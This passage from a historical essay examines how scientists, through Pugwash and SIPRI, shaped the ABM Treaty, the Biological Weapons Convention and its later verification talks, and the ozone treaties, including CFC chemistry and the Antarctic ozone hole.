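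The detailed limits mostly reflect what each government already had or could do without. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States kept the right to defend a field of missile silos, where it was already building. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the United States had obtained a worthless defence of its missiles and a useless defence of Washington that nobody wanted. A 1974 protocol reduced each side to one site.

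Defence officials also protected the future of the technology. They kept the right to test at agreed ranges, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify, and insisted on a withdrawal clause that the Soviet delegation and many American supporters of the treaty thought unnecessary. Adler gives the arms control community some credit here because its members had studied verification, periodic reviews and the conditions for leaving an agreement, but this does not show that they wanted this clause.

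### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista makes the fullest case that American scientists convinced Soviet colleagues that ABMs were destabilising, that these colleagues took the argument to political leaders, and that the leaders agreed to limits partly because of it. Von Hippel has said more simply that the Americans convinced the Soviet scientists and "the Soviet scientists convinced their leadership." There is good evidence that the Americans convinced their Soviet colleagues, but much weaker evidence that the argument influenced the leaders' decision.

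Nobody seriously doubts that the argument was American in origin. The Pugwash meetings spread it but did not invent it. There is good evidence that they changed the mind of at least one important Soviet scientist, Millionshchikov. Since Soviet scientists left few records of their private opinions, it is reasonable to suppose that others changed their minds too. The cases of Shchukin and Blagonravov show that the change was far from general, even after nearly four years of contact.

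The Pugwash meetings probably influenced what the Soviet scientists who attended believed about ABMs, although the evidence is circumstantial and they might have opposed ABMs anyway. Some Soviet citizens who never attended a meeting came to oppose them by thinking about the technology and reading American articles, but Evangelista considers these people unusually independent in their views of Soviet policy. Someone like Millionshchikov probably needed to hear the case several times, from people he had learned to trust, and in terms of Soviet interests, whereas American journals discussed the subject in terms of American ones.

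The link between the scientists and the leaders is the hardest to document. Millionshchikov and his colleagues had personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, to the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and to the commission that dealt with arms control. The president of the Academy, Mstislav Keldysh, was to give the visiting Americans lunch in December 1967, and he argued for relying on deterrence at an important meeting on offensive missiles. But historians have found very few instances of a scientist appealing directly to a leader about ABMs. Much of the Soviet record remains secret, so this is only weak evidence that such appeals were rare. Evangelista's account of this link, where it most needs proof, is therefore plausible but unproven.

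Soviet officials came to use the language of strategic stability, both in public and in talks with the Americans. This shows that they understood the argument, but not necessarily that they believed it, since diplomats who want an agreement have good reason to use the other side's vocabulary.

They could also have learned that vocabulary from American officials. In January 1964, the month the Udaipur conference opened, the American official William Foster proposed that both countries renounce ABMs, according to the ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, whom the Soviet arms negotiator Nazarkin (2024) cites. McNamara and Johnson pressed the idea on Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and he rejected it. His rejection suggests that American officials were poor messengers, as Evangelista's account would predict. But it came more than three years after Soviet scientists had first heard the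 argument, so they had evidently not convinced him by then either.

If American officials persuaded Soviet leaders, that challenges Evangelista's account much more than Adler's. Foster and McNamara were repeating ideas that American strategists and scientists had developed, and Adler expects an epistemic community to work partly through its own government. If Soviet leaders learned the argument at SALT, Pugwash deserves much less credit for persuading them, but the American community still deserves most of the credit Adler gives it.

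A simpler explanation is that Soviet leaders gave up very little. Several of their ABM projects had gone badly, and technical advisers may have concluded by 1970 that no system could stop a large American attack. In that case Brezhnev could have accepted strict limits without ever hearing the argument that defences were destabilising. The surviving evidence does not settle how optimistic Soviet leaders still were about the technology. If they still expected a defence to work, the scientists' warnings were probably important, because the leaders would have needed a strong reason to give it up.

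Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control success of almost any kind. Adler lists other Soviet motives, including better relations with the West, recognition as America's military equal, money for the civilian economy and fear of the American lead in technology. That fear fits ABMs especially well, since Laird and Packard expected American electronics to produce a better system than the Soviet Union could build. Soviet military thinking was also shifting during the 1960s, from striking first in a crisis to preserving the ability to retaliate. The armed forces drove much of that change, which made the case against ABMs easier to accept.

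None of these motives explains by itself why the limits fell so heavily on defences. A government that wanted a success, savings or equality could have sought them in an agreement on offensive missiles, and Soviet negotiators had always preferred to deal with offensive and defensive weapons together. Doubts about the technology and belief in strategic stability each explain the choice well enough. On the present evidence, the Soviet government is about as likely to have accepted these limits without the scientists' argument as to have needed it. The idea certainly reached Soviet officials and became law. The scientists probably helped make it Soviet policy, but nobody has shown that their part was decisive.

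### The American withdrawal

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, including weapons in space. A committee of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, drafted the reply, which said that the federation's view had not changed. Stone had travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for an ABM treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*. But the two governments had switched positions. Soviet leaders now defended the limits that Kosygin had once rejected, while officials in Washington looked for a reading of the treaty that would let them test new kinds of defence.

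Reagan's officials stayed in the treaty, but hardly because they accepted its reasoning. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* suggests that the United States saw no need to hurry to withdraw while the results of its missile defence programme were uncertain, particularly as other agreements limited Soviet offensive missiles. In the 1990s American supporters of missile defence argued that the technology had matured and that hostile states with a few missiles had become the main danger. *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, denied that abandoning the treaty would make nuclear war more likely and dismissed the stability argument as something Soviet leaders "used to argue". The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused.

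President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Workers broke ground at a missile defence site in Alaska a few days later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia had called the treaty "the cornerstone of strategic stability", but the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) finds that Russia's actual attitude had changed several times in the preceding years.

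Adler expected shared understandings between the superpowers to outlast their disagreements over long-term goals, and for thirty years this one did. But not everyone in Washington had ever shared it. Many of the officials who accepted the treaty in 1972 saw it as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready, and they included the withdrawal clause that Bush later used. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that, from their point of view, the withdrawal fulfilled the original bargain. Because supporters of strategic stability had won a text that both governments could sign, they had less reason to notice how many other advisers had agreed to it for a different purpose.

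The belief lasted best among the scientists who had spread it. Rathjens, who had defended it in Moscow in 1967, later wrote with the economist Carl Kaysen that Bush's decision to deploy interceptors in Alaska and California was strikingly similar to Johnson's decision on Sentinel. They thought neither president had any prospect of defending the population soon. By then the officials who made the decision did not share the scientists' view, and they needed to give only six months' notice to withdraw from the treaty.

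## The Biological Weapons Convention: study groups, trial inspections and access to ministers

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but states that joined it could still make and store both. Many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first. Some important states, including the United States and Japan, were still outside it in 1959.

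The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 closed this gap for germs and toxins (poisons that living things produce) by banning their possession. Scientists connected with Pugwash had worked on the problem since 1959, and some of them could talk directly to a British minister and to Henry Kissinger. They had also organised trial inspections, but the convention includes none.

Much of what historians know about this work comes from Perry Robinson, who took part in it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hired him in 1968, when he was a chemist training as a patent lawyer. According to SIPRI's obituary, he later helped found Pugwash's group on chemical weapons. He relied on published records where he could, but he was assessing his own colleagues' achievements.

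### The 1959 conference

During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United Nations forces of spreading disease, and no international body was equipped to investigate. Brock Chisholm, the Canadian physician who ran the World Health Organization (WHO), offered the organisation's help. The United States preferred that the Red Cross investigate, but the Soviet Union vetoed that proposal in the Security Council. Chisholm later attended the first Pugwash conference. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist on the WHO's staff, became the main organiser of Pugwash's work on chemical and biological weapons and still led it four decades later.

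Kaplan helped to plan the fifth Pugwash conference, which brought 26 people to Nova Scotia in August 1959. According to Perry Robinson, scientists from both blocs who knew the relevant fields had not met to discuss these weapons since the Cold War began. Mikhail Dubinin, a chemist long associated with Soviet preparations for chemical warfare, was remarkably open. He estimated that about two milligrams of certain nerve agents on the skin would kill a person. Western governments still classified even the chemical identity of these agents, and the US Army did not publish its own estimate for about twenty years.

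The participants unanimously adopted a statement warning that any nation might produce chemical and biological weapons, whether or not it had nuclear ones. They wanted every state to join the Geneva Protocol and give up the right to retaliate in kind. They also wanted governments to end secrecy in microbiology and related research, and proposed an international scientific committee that could investigate accusations. But they thought controlling these weapons "by any system of inspection" would be far harder than controlling atomic weapons.

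The conference proposed no further work, and Pugwash paid the subject little attention for the next four years. In 1962 a working group at another conference agreed that the procedures planned for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological ones. Perry Robinson finds this astonishing. Inspectors could count missiles and reactors, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample. He thinks the physicists who dominated Pugwash were too inclined to treat every weapon like a nuclear one.

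### The biological warfare study group

Biologists revived the subject at Dubrovnik in September 1963. Ivan Málek, a Czechoslovak microbiologist, and Karel Raska, who directed the WHO's work on communicable diseases, presented a paper calling for talks on biological disarmament. They argued that biological weapons were easier to obtain than nuclear ones and that a country could hardly protect itself against them.

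Málek, Kaplan and four others also discussed the problem on the beach. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had just visited the Armaments Control Agency of the Western European Union, a defence pact. The agency's inspectors regularly visited laboratories in member countries to examine production records and the direction of research. The system had begun in 1959, partly to make West German rearmament acceptable to neighbouring countries. The group suggested trying something similar in a few Eastern, Western and neutral countries. If it worked, it could provide the basis for a treaty.

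A year later, at Karlovy Vary, 16 of the 74 conference participants formed a special working group and turned the suggestion into six recommendations. They proposed a study group of six to eight people, who would design a trial inspection scheme for a few Central European countries and consider how to handle accusations. It should start with microbes and leave chemical and radiological weapons for later. They hoped to get funding from a peace research institute that Sweden was planning to set up.

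The study group that Pugwash created was larger than originally proposed. Between 12 and 26 people attended each of its seven meetings from 1964 to 1969, and a total of 64 people from 16 countries took part. Perry Robinson thinks Pugwash gave biological weapons their own group partly to keep physicists from dominating the discussion. The superpowers might settle nuclear arms control between themselves, but many countries could make biological weapons, so controlling them required an agreement among many countries.

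### SIPRI takes over the inspections

Detailed planning for the trial inspections began in Stockholm in October 1965. Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Denmark and Austria had shown serious interest, and the Swedish microbiologist Carl-Göran Hedén received money to coordinate the work. An official from the Western European agency advised the group on the questionnaires that laboratories should complete before a visit. The group also planned joint research on identifying microbes quickly. If this research worked as an international project, governments would have less reason to do it secretly in military laboratories.

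SIPRI opened in July 1966 with money from the Swedish parliament, and by the end of the year it was running both projects. It added a study of whether states could ban tests of biological weapons. The study group wanted to keep its own link with Pugwash's leaders "because of the political aims to be achieved by the work". But SIPRI grew reluctant to accept supervision. So many of the group's members worked on SIPRI's projects that by 1970 they saw little point in meeting separately.

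The arrangement gave the scientists staff and money, and brought them closer to the Swedish government, which had its own aims. The Foreign Ministry was about to take a leading part in international talks on these weapons, and the General Staff wanted the group's help in strengthening the Geneva Protocol.

SIPRI's researchers visited facilities in several parts of Europe, though Perry Robinson doesn't report what they found. The visits could show how much an inspection would disturb a laboratory's work, but because the hosts had agreed to take part, they were a poor test of whether inspectors could catch a government hiding something.

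SIPRI also compiled a six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare. It published the volumes between 1971 and 1975, too late for much of the negotiation, but from late 1968 it gave draft chapters to the delegations. The staff wrote for an imaginary reader, a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation in Geneva, because the large powers could do such research themselves.

### One treaty or two?

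The Geneva Protocol covered chemical and biological weapons together, and the scientists disagreed about whether a new treaty should do the same. In October 1965 the study group decided to leave chemical weapons aside. Armies had relied on them for too long to give them up quickly, whereas biological weapons were less developed and governments might still agree to renounce them.

Six months earlier, a Pugwash working group that included several of the same people had argued the opposite. It described the possible agents as a continuous range, from those that temporarily disable people to those that kill. It reasoned that neither soldiers nor the public would keep to a line drawn within that range, so armies that used one kind of agent might go on to use the rest.

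SIPRI adopted this second argument. The United States was using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and SIPRI's researchers thought a treaty limited to biological weapons would appear to condone that. Their public opposition to treating biological and chemical weapons separately made the institute look anti-Western to many people, especially as the Soviet Union also insisted on a single treaty until March 1971.

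Because of this dispute, the study group only partly fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its members agreed on why germ weapons were dangerous and wanted both kinds of weapon banned, but they could not agree on what governments should negotiate first, which was the main policy choice of the time.

The study group was right about the timing, as governments concluded a biological treaty in 1972 and took two more decades to agree on a chemical one. SIPRI's concern also had some effect, since Article IX of the 1972 convention obliges its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons in good faith. A combined treaty would probably have come much later, but it might have included inspections for biological weapons, because the chemical treaty provides for inspections of its own.

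### Mulley and the British papers

Sweden proposed in 1967 that the Geneva disarmament conference take up chemical and biological weapons, and the talks began the next year. Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible, told the cabinet on 12 July 1968 that progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Perry Robinson takes this from the diary of Barbara Castle, a cabinet minister. The British hoped that if the United States joined a treaty on germ weapons alone, it would find it much harder to stay outside the Protocol.

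Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in a working paper in August 1968 and presented a full draft in July 1969. Before the working paper, people connected with SIPRI had privately encouraged British ministers to support the plan and told them about the trial inspections, though SIPRI later opposed the initiative in public. SIPRI's first director, Robert Neild, had come from the British Treasury, and Perry Robinson names him among the scientists and scholars whose contacts with Mulley and Kissinger mattered.

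Perry Robinson claims that Pugwash "promoted" the British initiative at several levels, which seems fair. There is less reason to think that Pugwash originated it. The ministers were considering an existing plan, and the argument Castle recorded was about American diplomacy. Meselson later recalled that the British already had a draft treaty on file. The scientists probably made it easier for Mulley to take the proposal forward, since he could tell colleagues that independent experts had been working on the practical problems.

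### Meselson, Kissinger and Nixon's decisions

Meselson was well known in biology for an experiment that showed how DNA copies itself. In the summer of 1963 he took a temporary job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and chose chemical and biological weapons instead. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he describes a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, where a colonel showed him a building for producing anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why the army made them, the colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

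Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it would lose that advantage if a cheap weapon of comparable power became available. He wrote papers making this case, but the White House said it was too busy to look into the subject. Then the West German defence minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored in his country. The request went to cabinet-level officials in Washington, and Meselson says many more people began to read his papers.

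Meselson already knew Kissinger well. They worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and ate lunch in the same kitchen, and from 1966 Meselson attended Kissinger's monthly seminar on arms control. In May 1967 they were both in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, for meetings of different Pugwash study groups, and Meselson told Kissinger about his group's ideas. Perry Robinson calls this Kissinger's first exposure to serious arms control thinking about biological weapons. Pugwash provided a good occasion for the conversation, but they could have had it at Harvard.

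After Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Kissinger as national security adviser, Meselson ran into Kissinger at Boston airport. Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space, which Kissinger passed to Nixon. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists unpublished articles that Meselson wrote for Kissinger. According to Meselson in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he also tried to persuade Congress and briefed senators in a closed session on 30 April 1969.

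On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He also supported the British draft treaty and said he would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol.

Kissinger's staff had collected advice from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's science advisers, the State Department and Pentagon analysts. Officials who favoured renunciation argued that germ weapons had little military value because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. If these arguments decided the matter, Nixon gave up weapons he didn't need, and Meselson merely encouraged an easy decision.

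*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes that the weapons were useless. Secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a very large scale. The review finds it more plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile countries, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that germ weapons were not worth the effort. It adds that critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of herbicides in the Vietnam War, so Nixon had reason to welcome a decision that would look humane.

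The fear of a poor man's atomic bomb is essentially Meselson's argument of 1963, and the Pugwash conference of 1959 had given a similar warning. This explanation may therefore partly reflect the scientists' influence rather than compete with it. But planners could have reached the same conclusion on their own, since the colonel at Fort Detrick evidently knew that anthrax was cheap. Low military value helps to explain why Nixon could give up the weapons with so little military loss, but it is a weaker reason for wanting a treaty that bound everyone else. Meselson probably helped Kissinger see why a treaty was worth having, but nobody has shown that Nixon would have kept the weapons without Meselson.

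There is better evidence that he influenced the decision on toxins, which Nixon's November announcement had not mentioned. Officials disagreed about whether toxins were biological or chemical weapons, because bacteria make toxins such as botulinum but chemists might learn to make them too. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using toxins, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. In his paper for Nixon, Kissinger favoured a compromise that would give up toxins from living organisms and allow those that chemists made.

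Meselson sent Kissinger a memorandum called "What Policy for Toxins", and Kissinger's copy has his assistant's notes on it. In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins, however they were made, as Meselson had recommended. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that the only section that had mattered to Nixon was the one on the president's authority and credibility. That section quoted a Washington Post editorial writer who had asked how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism".

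If Meselson remembers this correctly, a scientist won the argument with a political point borrowed from a journalist, and Nixon paid little attention to the technical pages. Meselson was 94 when he gave the interview and made some slips, such as saying that Reagan had proposed the ABM Treaty. The annotated memorandum is firmer evidence that his advice reached Kissinger's office before the decision. But the State Department had recommended the same thing, so Nixon might have chosen it anyway.

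The decision affected how the treaty dealt with toxins. The British draft of 1969 covered only biological agents, and Meselson says that Britain wanted to treat toxins as chemical weapons. Britain added toxins in a revised draft in 1970. Article I of the convention covers them "whatever their origin or method of production", as Meselson had argued it should. This is the closest match between any part of the convention and a scientist's known advice to an official.

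### What the 1972 text bans and what it omits

The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins. Article II required the parties to destroy what they had, or convert it to peaceful use, within nine months.

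Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. *The BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) explains that the ban applies to everything relevant unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and amounts. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify a tonne. The convention doesn't need a list of banned germs, so it covers organisms that nobody has discovered yet. However, the rule makes violations harder to prove, because an inspector who finds anthrax beside a fermenter still has to decide what the owners intend to do with them.

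The convention provides for no inspectors. Its parties agree to consult one another, and a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The British draft of 1969 included a provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged use, but the negotiators dropped it.

In February 1971 Pugwash brought 28 specialists to Geneva to discuss rapid detection and a monitoring system that had come out of SIPRI's research. By then the governments were deciding to do without serious verification. Perry Robinson says the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this "for quite different reasons", while other countries were less content. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and relied on nuclear deterrence. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, including in the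 test ban talks, and was later found to have had a programme to hide.

The scientists' proposal to ban possession went through every stage from discussion to binding law. Their inspection scheme interested some smaller governments, but there is no sign that Washington or Moscow adopted it. The trials had come too late to change many minds, and they had covered only part of what a suspicious government would want to know. The scientists' own 1959 statement had also supported the view that inspection was nearly hopeless.

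### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its work on biological weapons. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

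Scientists helped persuade the Soviet leadership to expand its biological weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told Brezhnev in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that the Soviet Union was falling behind. This account comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992. Ovchinnikov may also have seen military money as a way to rebuild Soviet biology after Stalin's government had suppressed genetics.

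The Academy's closeness to the Soviet leadership probably helped arms control when Millionshchikov argued for limits on missile defences, but it later helped Ovchinnikov promote the biological weapons that his government had just promised to give up.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation Meselson considered plausible in the 1980s. The Russian government let foreign scientists in after the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a decade after the deaths. Meselson then led a team that investigated in Sverdlovsk and showed that the spores had spread through the air from the facility. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. Guthrie (2025), in a presentation for Pugwash, lists "Confirming Sverdlovsk allegations" among Pugwash's activities on biological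 weapons.

It is hard to know whether inspections under the convention would have exposed Biopreparat. British and American experts visited several of its institutes in January 1991 and concluded that they were working on weapons, despite their hosts' denials. But a senior scientist had defected in 1989 and told the British what to look for. Routine visits without that help might have found only vaccine research. Even so, they would have made the programme more difficult to run, because its managers would have had to prepare every site for inspection.

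### How the chemical treaty got its inspectors

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, which an agency in The Hague carries out. In 1974 Pugwash set up a study group on chemical weapons, which held 25 meetings over 18 years. The group organised trial visits to industrial plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Company managers learned what a treaty would require of them, and the scientists learned how to check a factory without seeing its legitimate secrets. Governments later held trial inspections of their own.

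The group also worked with SIPRI on thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that textile manufacturers use as a solvent. Iraq had been buying it on the world market to make weapons. The researchers traced who normally produced and bought the chemical worldwide, to compare the control systems negotiators were considering. Perry Robinson says the study had "concrete influence" on the treaty, including its schedules, the lists that determine how closely states must watch each chemical. Thiodiglycol is on the second of the three schedules. He does not identify the wording that changed, and he had helped to lead the group, so his claim still needs support from the negotiators' papers.

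The chemical scientists had several advantages over their predecessors. They had almost two decades to work, and by 1992 members of national negotiating teams outnumbered everyone else at their workshops. The Soviet Union had begun to accept foreign inspectors. The chemical industry also wanted a treaty. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson recalls that Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help with the negotiations because the industry's reputation had suffered after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 book about pesticides. Perry Robinson concedes that the companies might have joined in without Pugwash, but he thinks they would have done so more slowly and with more friction.

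### The 2001 protocol and the talks of 2026

The biological convention had no means of verification, and its parties first tried to compensate with voluntary exchanges of information. In 1995 they began to negotiate a protocol that would add legally binding checks. Pugwash scientists held workshops alongside these talks, as they had for the chemical treaty, and 177 people from 37 countries attended the first eight. The negotiations stopped after the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

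Meselson, who had been on an American delegation to one of the meetings, blames the drug manufacturers' association. He says it assumed that factory visits would harm its members and never asked their chief executives. Roy Vagelos, who had run Merck, told him over lunch that the industry "would welcome verification". Vagelos explained that a drug's price depends mostly on research, clinical trials and marketing, so a rival would gain little from seeing how a factory makes it. But he would not have let inspectors into his research laboratories. Vagelos could not speak for the whole industry, and the lunch took place after the United States had pulled out.

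The parties avoided the subject of verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group decides by consensus. According to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft, and Iran and Russia were the two that had raised objections at recent sessions.

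The parties also disagree about verification in other ways. In February 2026 they agreed that the review conference due in 2027 should create another group to discuss it, but the United States wanted that group to consider only the ban and the duty to destroy weapons. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. In August the American delegation also raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to Guthrie's (2026) daily reports on the talks.

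Delegates have made more progress on a permanent arrangement for scientific advice, which the convention has never had. Its experts would serve as individuals and report to the parties every year. At the August session, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, stressed how quickly the science was moving and mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates settled several details of the advisory arrangement but remained deeply divided over when a state may refuse to export biological materials and technology.

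*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft by the end of August. None of it counts unless they agree on the whole document. They had five working days left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

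Pugwash has also returned to the subject. Its new working group on chemical and biological weapons held its first event in October 2025, and Pugwash (2025) reports that more than 75 people joined online to suggest what the group should work on. If the diplomats in Geneva finish their report in December, it will recommend further talks on verification, and the 2027 review conference will have to decide whether to hold them.

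## The ozone treaties: how assessments supplied the terms of a bargain

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has required regular reviews by expert panels from the start, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments have used these reviews to turn a 50 percent cut into an almost complete ban. In his study of the case, Peter Haas credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with driving the outcome. Other scholars give more weight to how officials framed the science, to formal assessments, or to American pressure and the chemical industry's change of position.

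### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers adopted them as refrigerants around 1930 because they are not poisonous and do not burn, and later used them in spray cans and foam and as solvents. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the atmosphere. He assumed they were harmless because they hardly react with anything.

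Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to them. In June 1974 they proposed in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a free oxygen atom releases the chlorine, which can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound. CFCs also last for decades, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped.

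The hypothesis became widely known that September, when the chemists presented it at a conference of the American Chemical Society. Some companies and governments acted before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. According to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, Johnson Wax announced within about a year that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and the United States had banned CFC aerosols by October 1978. The ban exempted a few essential uses. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. DuPont, the largest producer, denied that there was a problem. In 1980 the European Community limited its CFC production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30 percent, but European factories had capacity to spare, so their output could still grow.

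Forecasts of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16.5 percent in 1979 and fell to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, notes that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes occur in the stratosphere, and that most models included about 150 or fewer. The forecasts also depended on economics. Scenarios in which CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year produced 90 percent more harm to health than scenarios with 1.2 percent growth.

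### The Antarctic hole and what was known in 1987

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a much larger ozone loss than any model had predicted. October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. A hundred Dobson units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure.

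Molina and Rowland's cycle could not explain this because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, where the spring sun is weak. Some scientists suggested that winds were bringing up air with little ozone, and others blamed nitrogen compounds that solar activity had produced. A third group suspected chlorine reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

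The third group was right. In winter a ring of winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Stable chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms when spring arrives. The atoms react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide (ClO), as in the original cycle. But there is so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules react with each other, and sunlight then frees the chlorine without the free oxygen atoms that the original cycle needs.

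When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they knew that CFCs were accumulating, that laboratory chemistry supported the chlorine theory, and that the Antarctic ozone hole was real. Scientists had not settled what caused the hole, and nobody had shown a decline in ozone over the rest of the world that could be attributed to CFCs.

Scientists were sending research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile that month. They found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, and announced their first results two weeks after the signing. In October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told senators there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than a hundred scientists, reported that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent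 since 1969. The strongest evidence against CFCs therefore came too late to explain the original treaty, but it helps explain why governments tightened the treaty so soon.

### Vienna, Leesburg and Würzburg

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought 33 countries together to discuss ozone in March 1977, and formal talks on a treaty began in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, which most of them had already banned. The European Community wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity like the one it had already adopted, so each proposal would put most of the new costs on the other side.

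They couldn't resolve this, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limit on any chemical. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and monitoring, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", and they could add protocols later. Delegates also asked UNEP to hold workshops on CFCs and restart talks on a protocol. The convention was weak, but it gave governments a schedule for returning to the subject. The British paper on the Antarctic appeared two months later.

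Meanwhile Robert Watson of NASA, the American space agency, was coordinating a scientific assessment, an expert review of existing knowledge written for governments. NASA produced it with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and other agencies in the United States and Europe. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed to the three-volume report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, published in 1986. It reported that the amounts of the two most common CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years. It projected that if emissions continued at the 1980 rate, the world would lose an average of about 9 percent of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century.

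That forecast was within the range of earlier ones, but American and European agencies had sponsored the assessment together, so it was harder for either side to answer it with a national report of its own.

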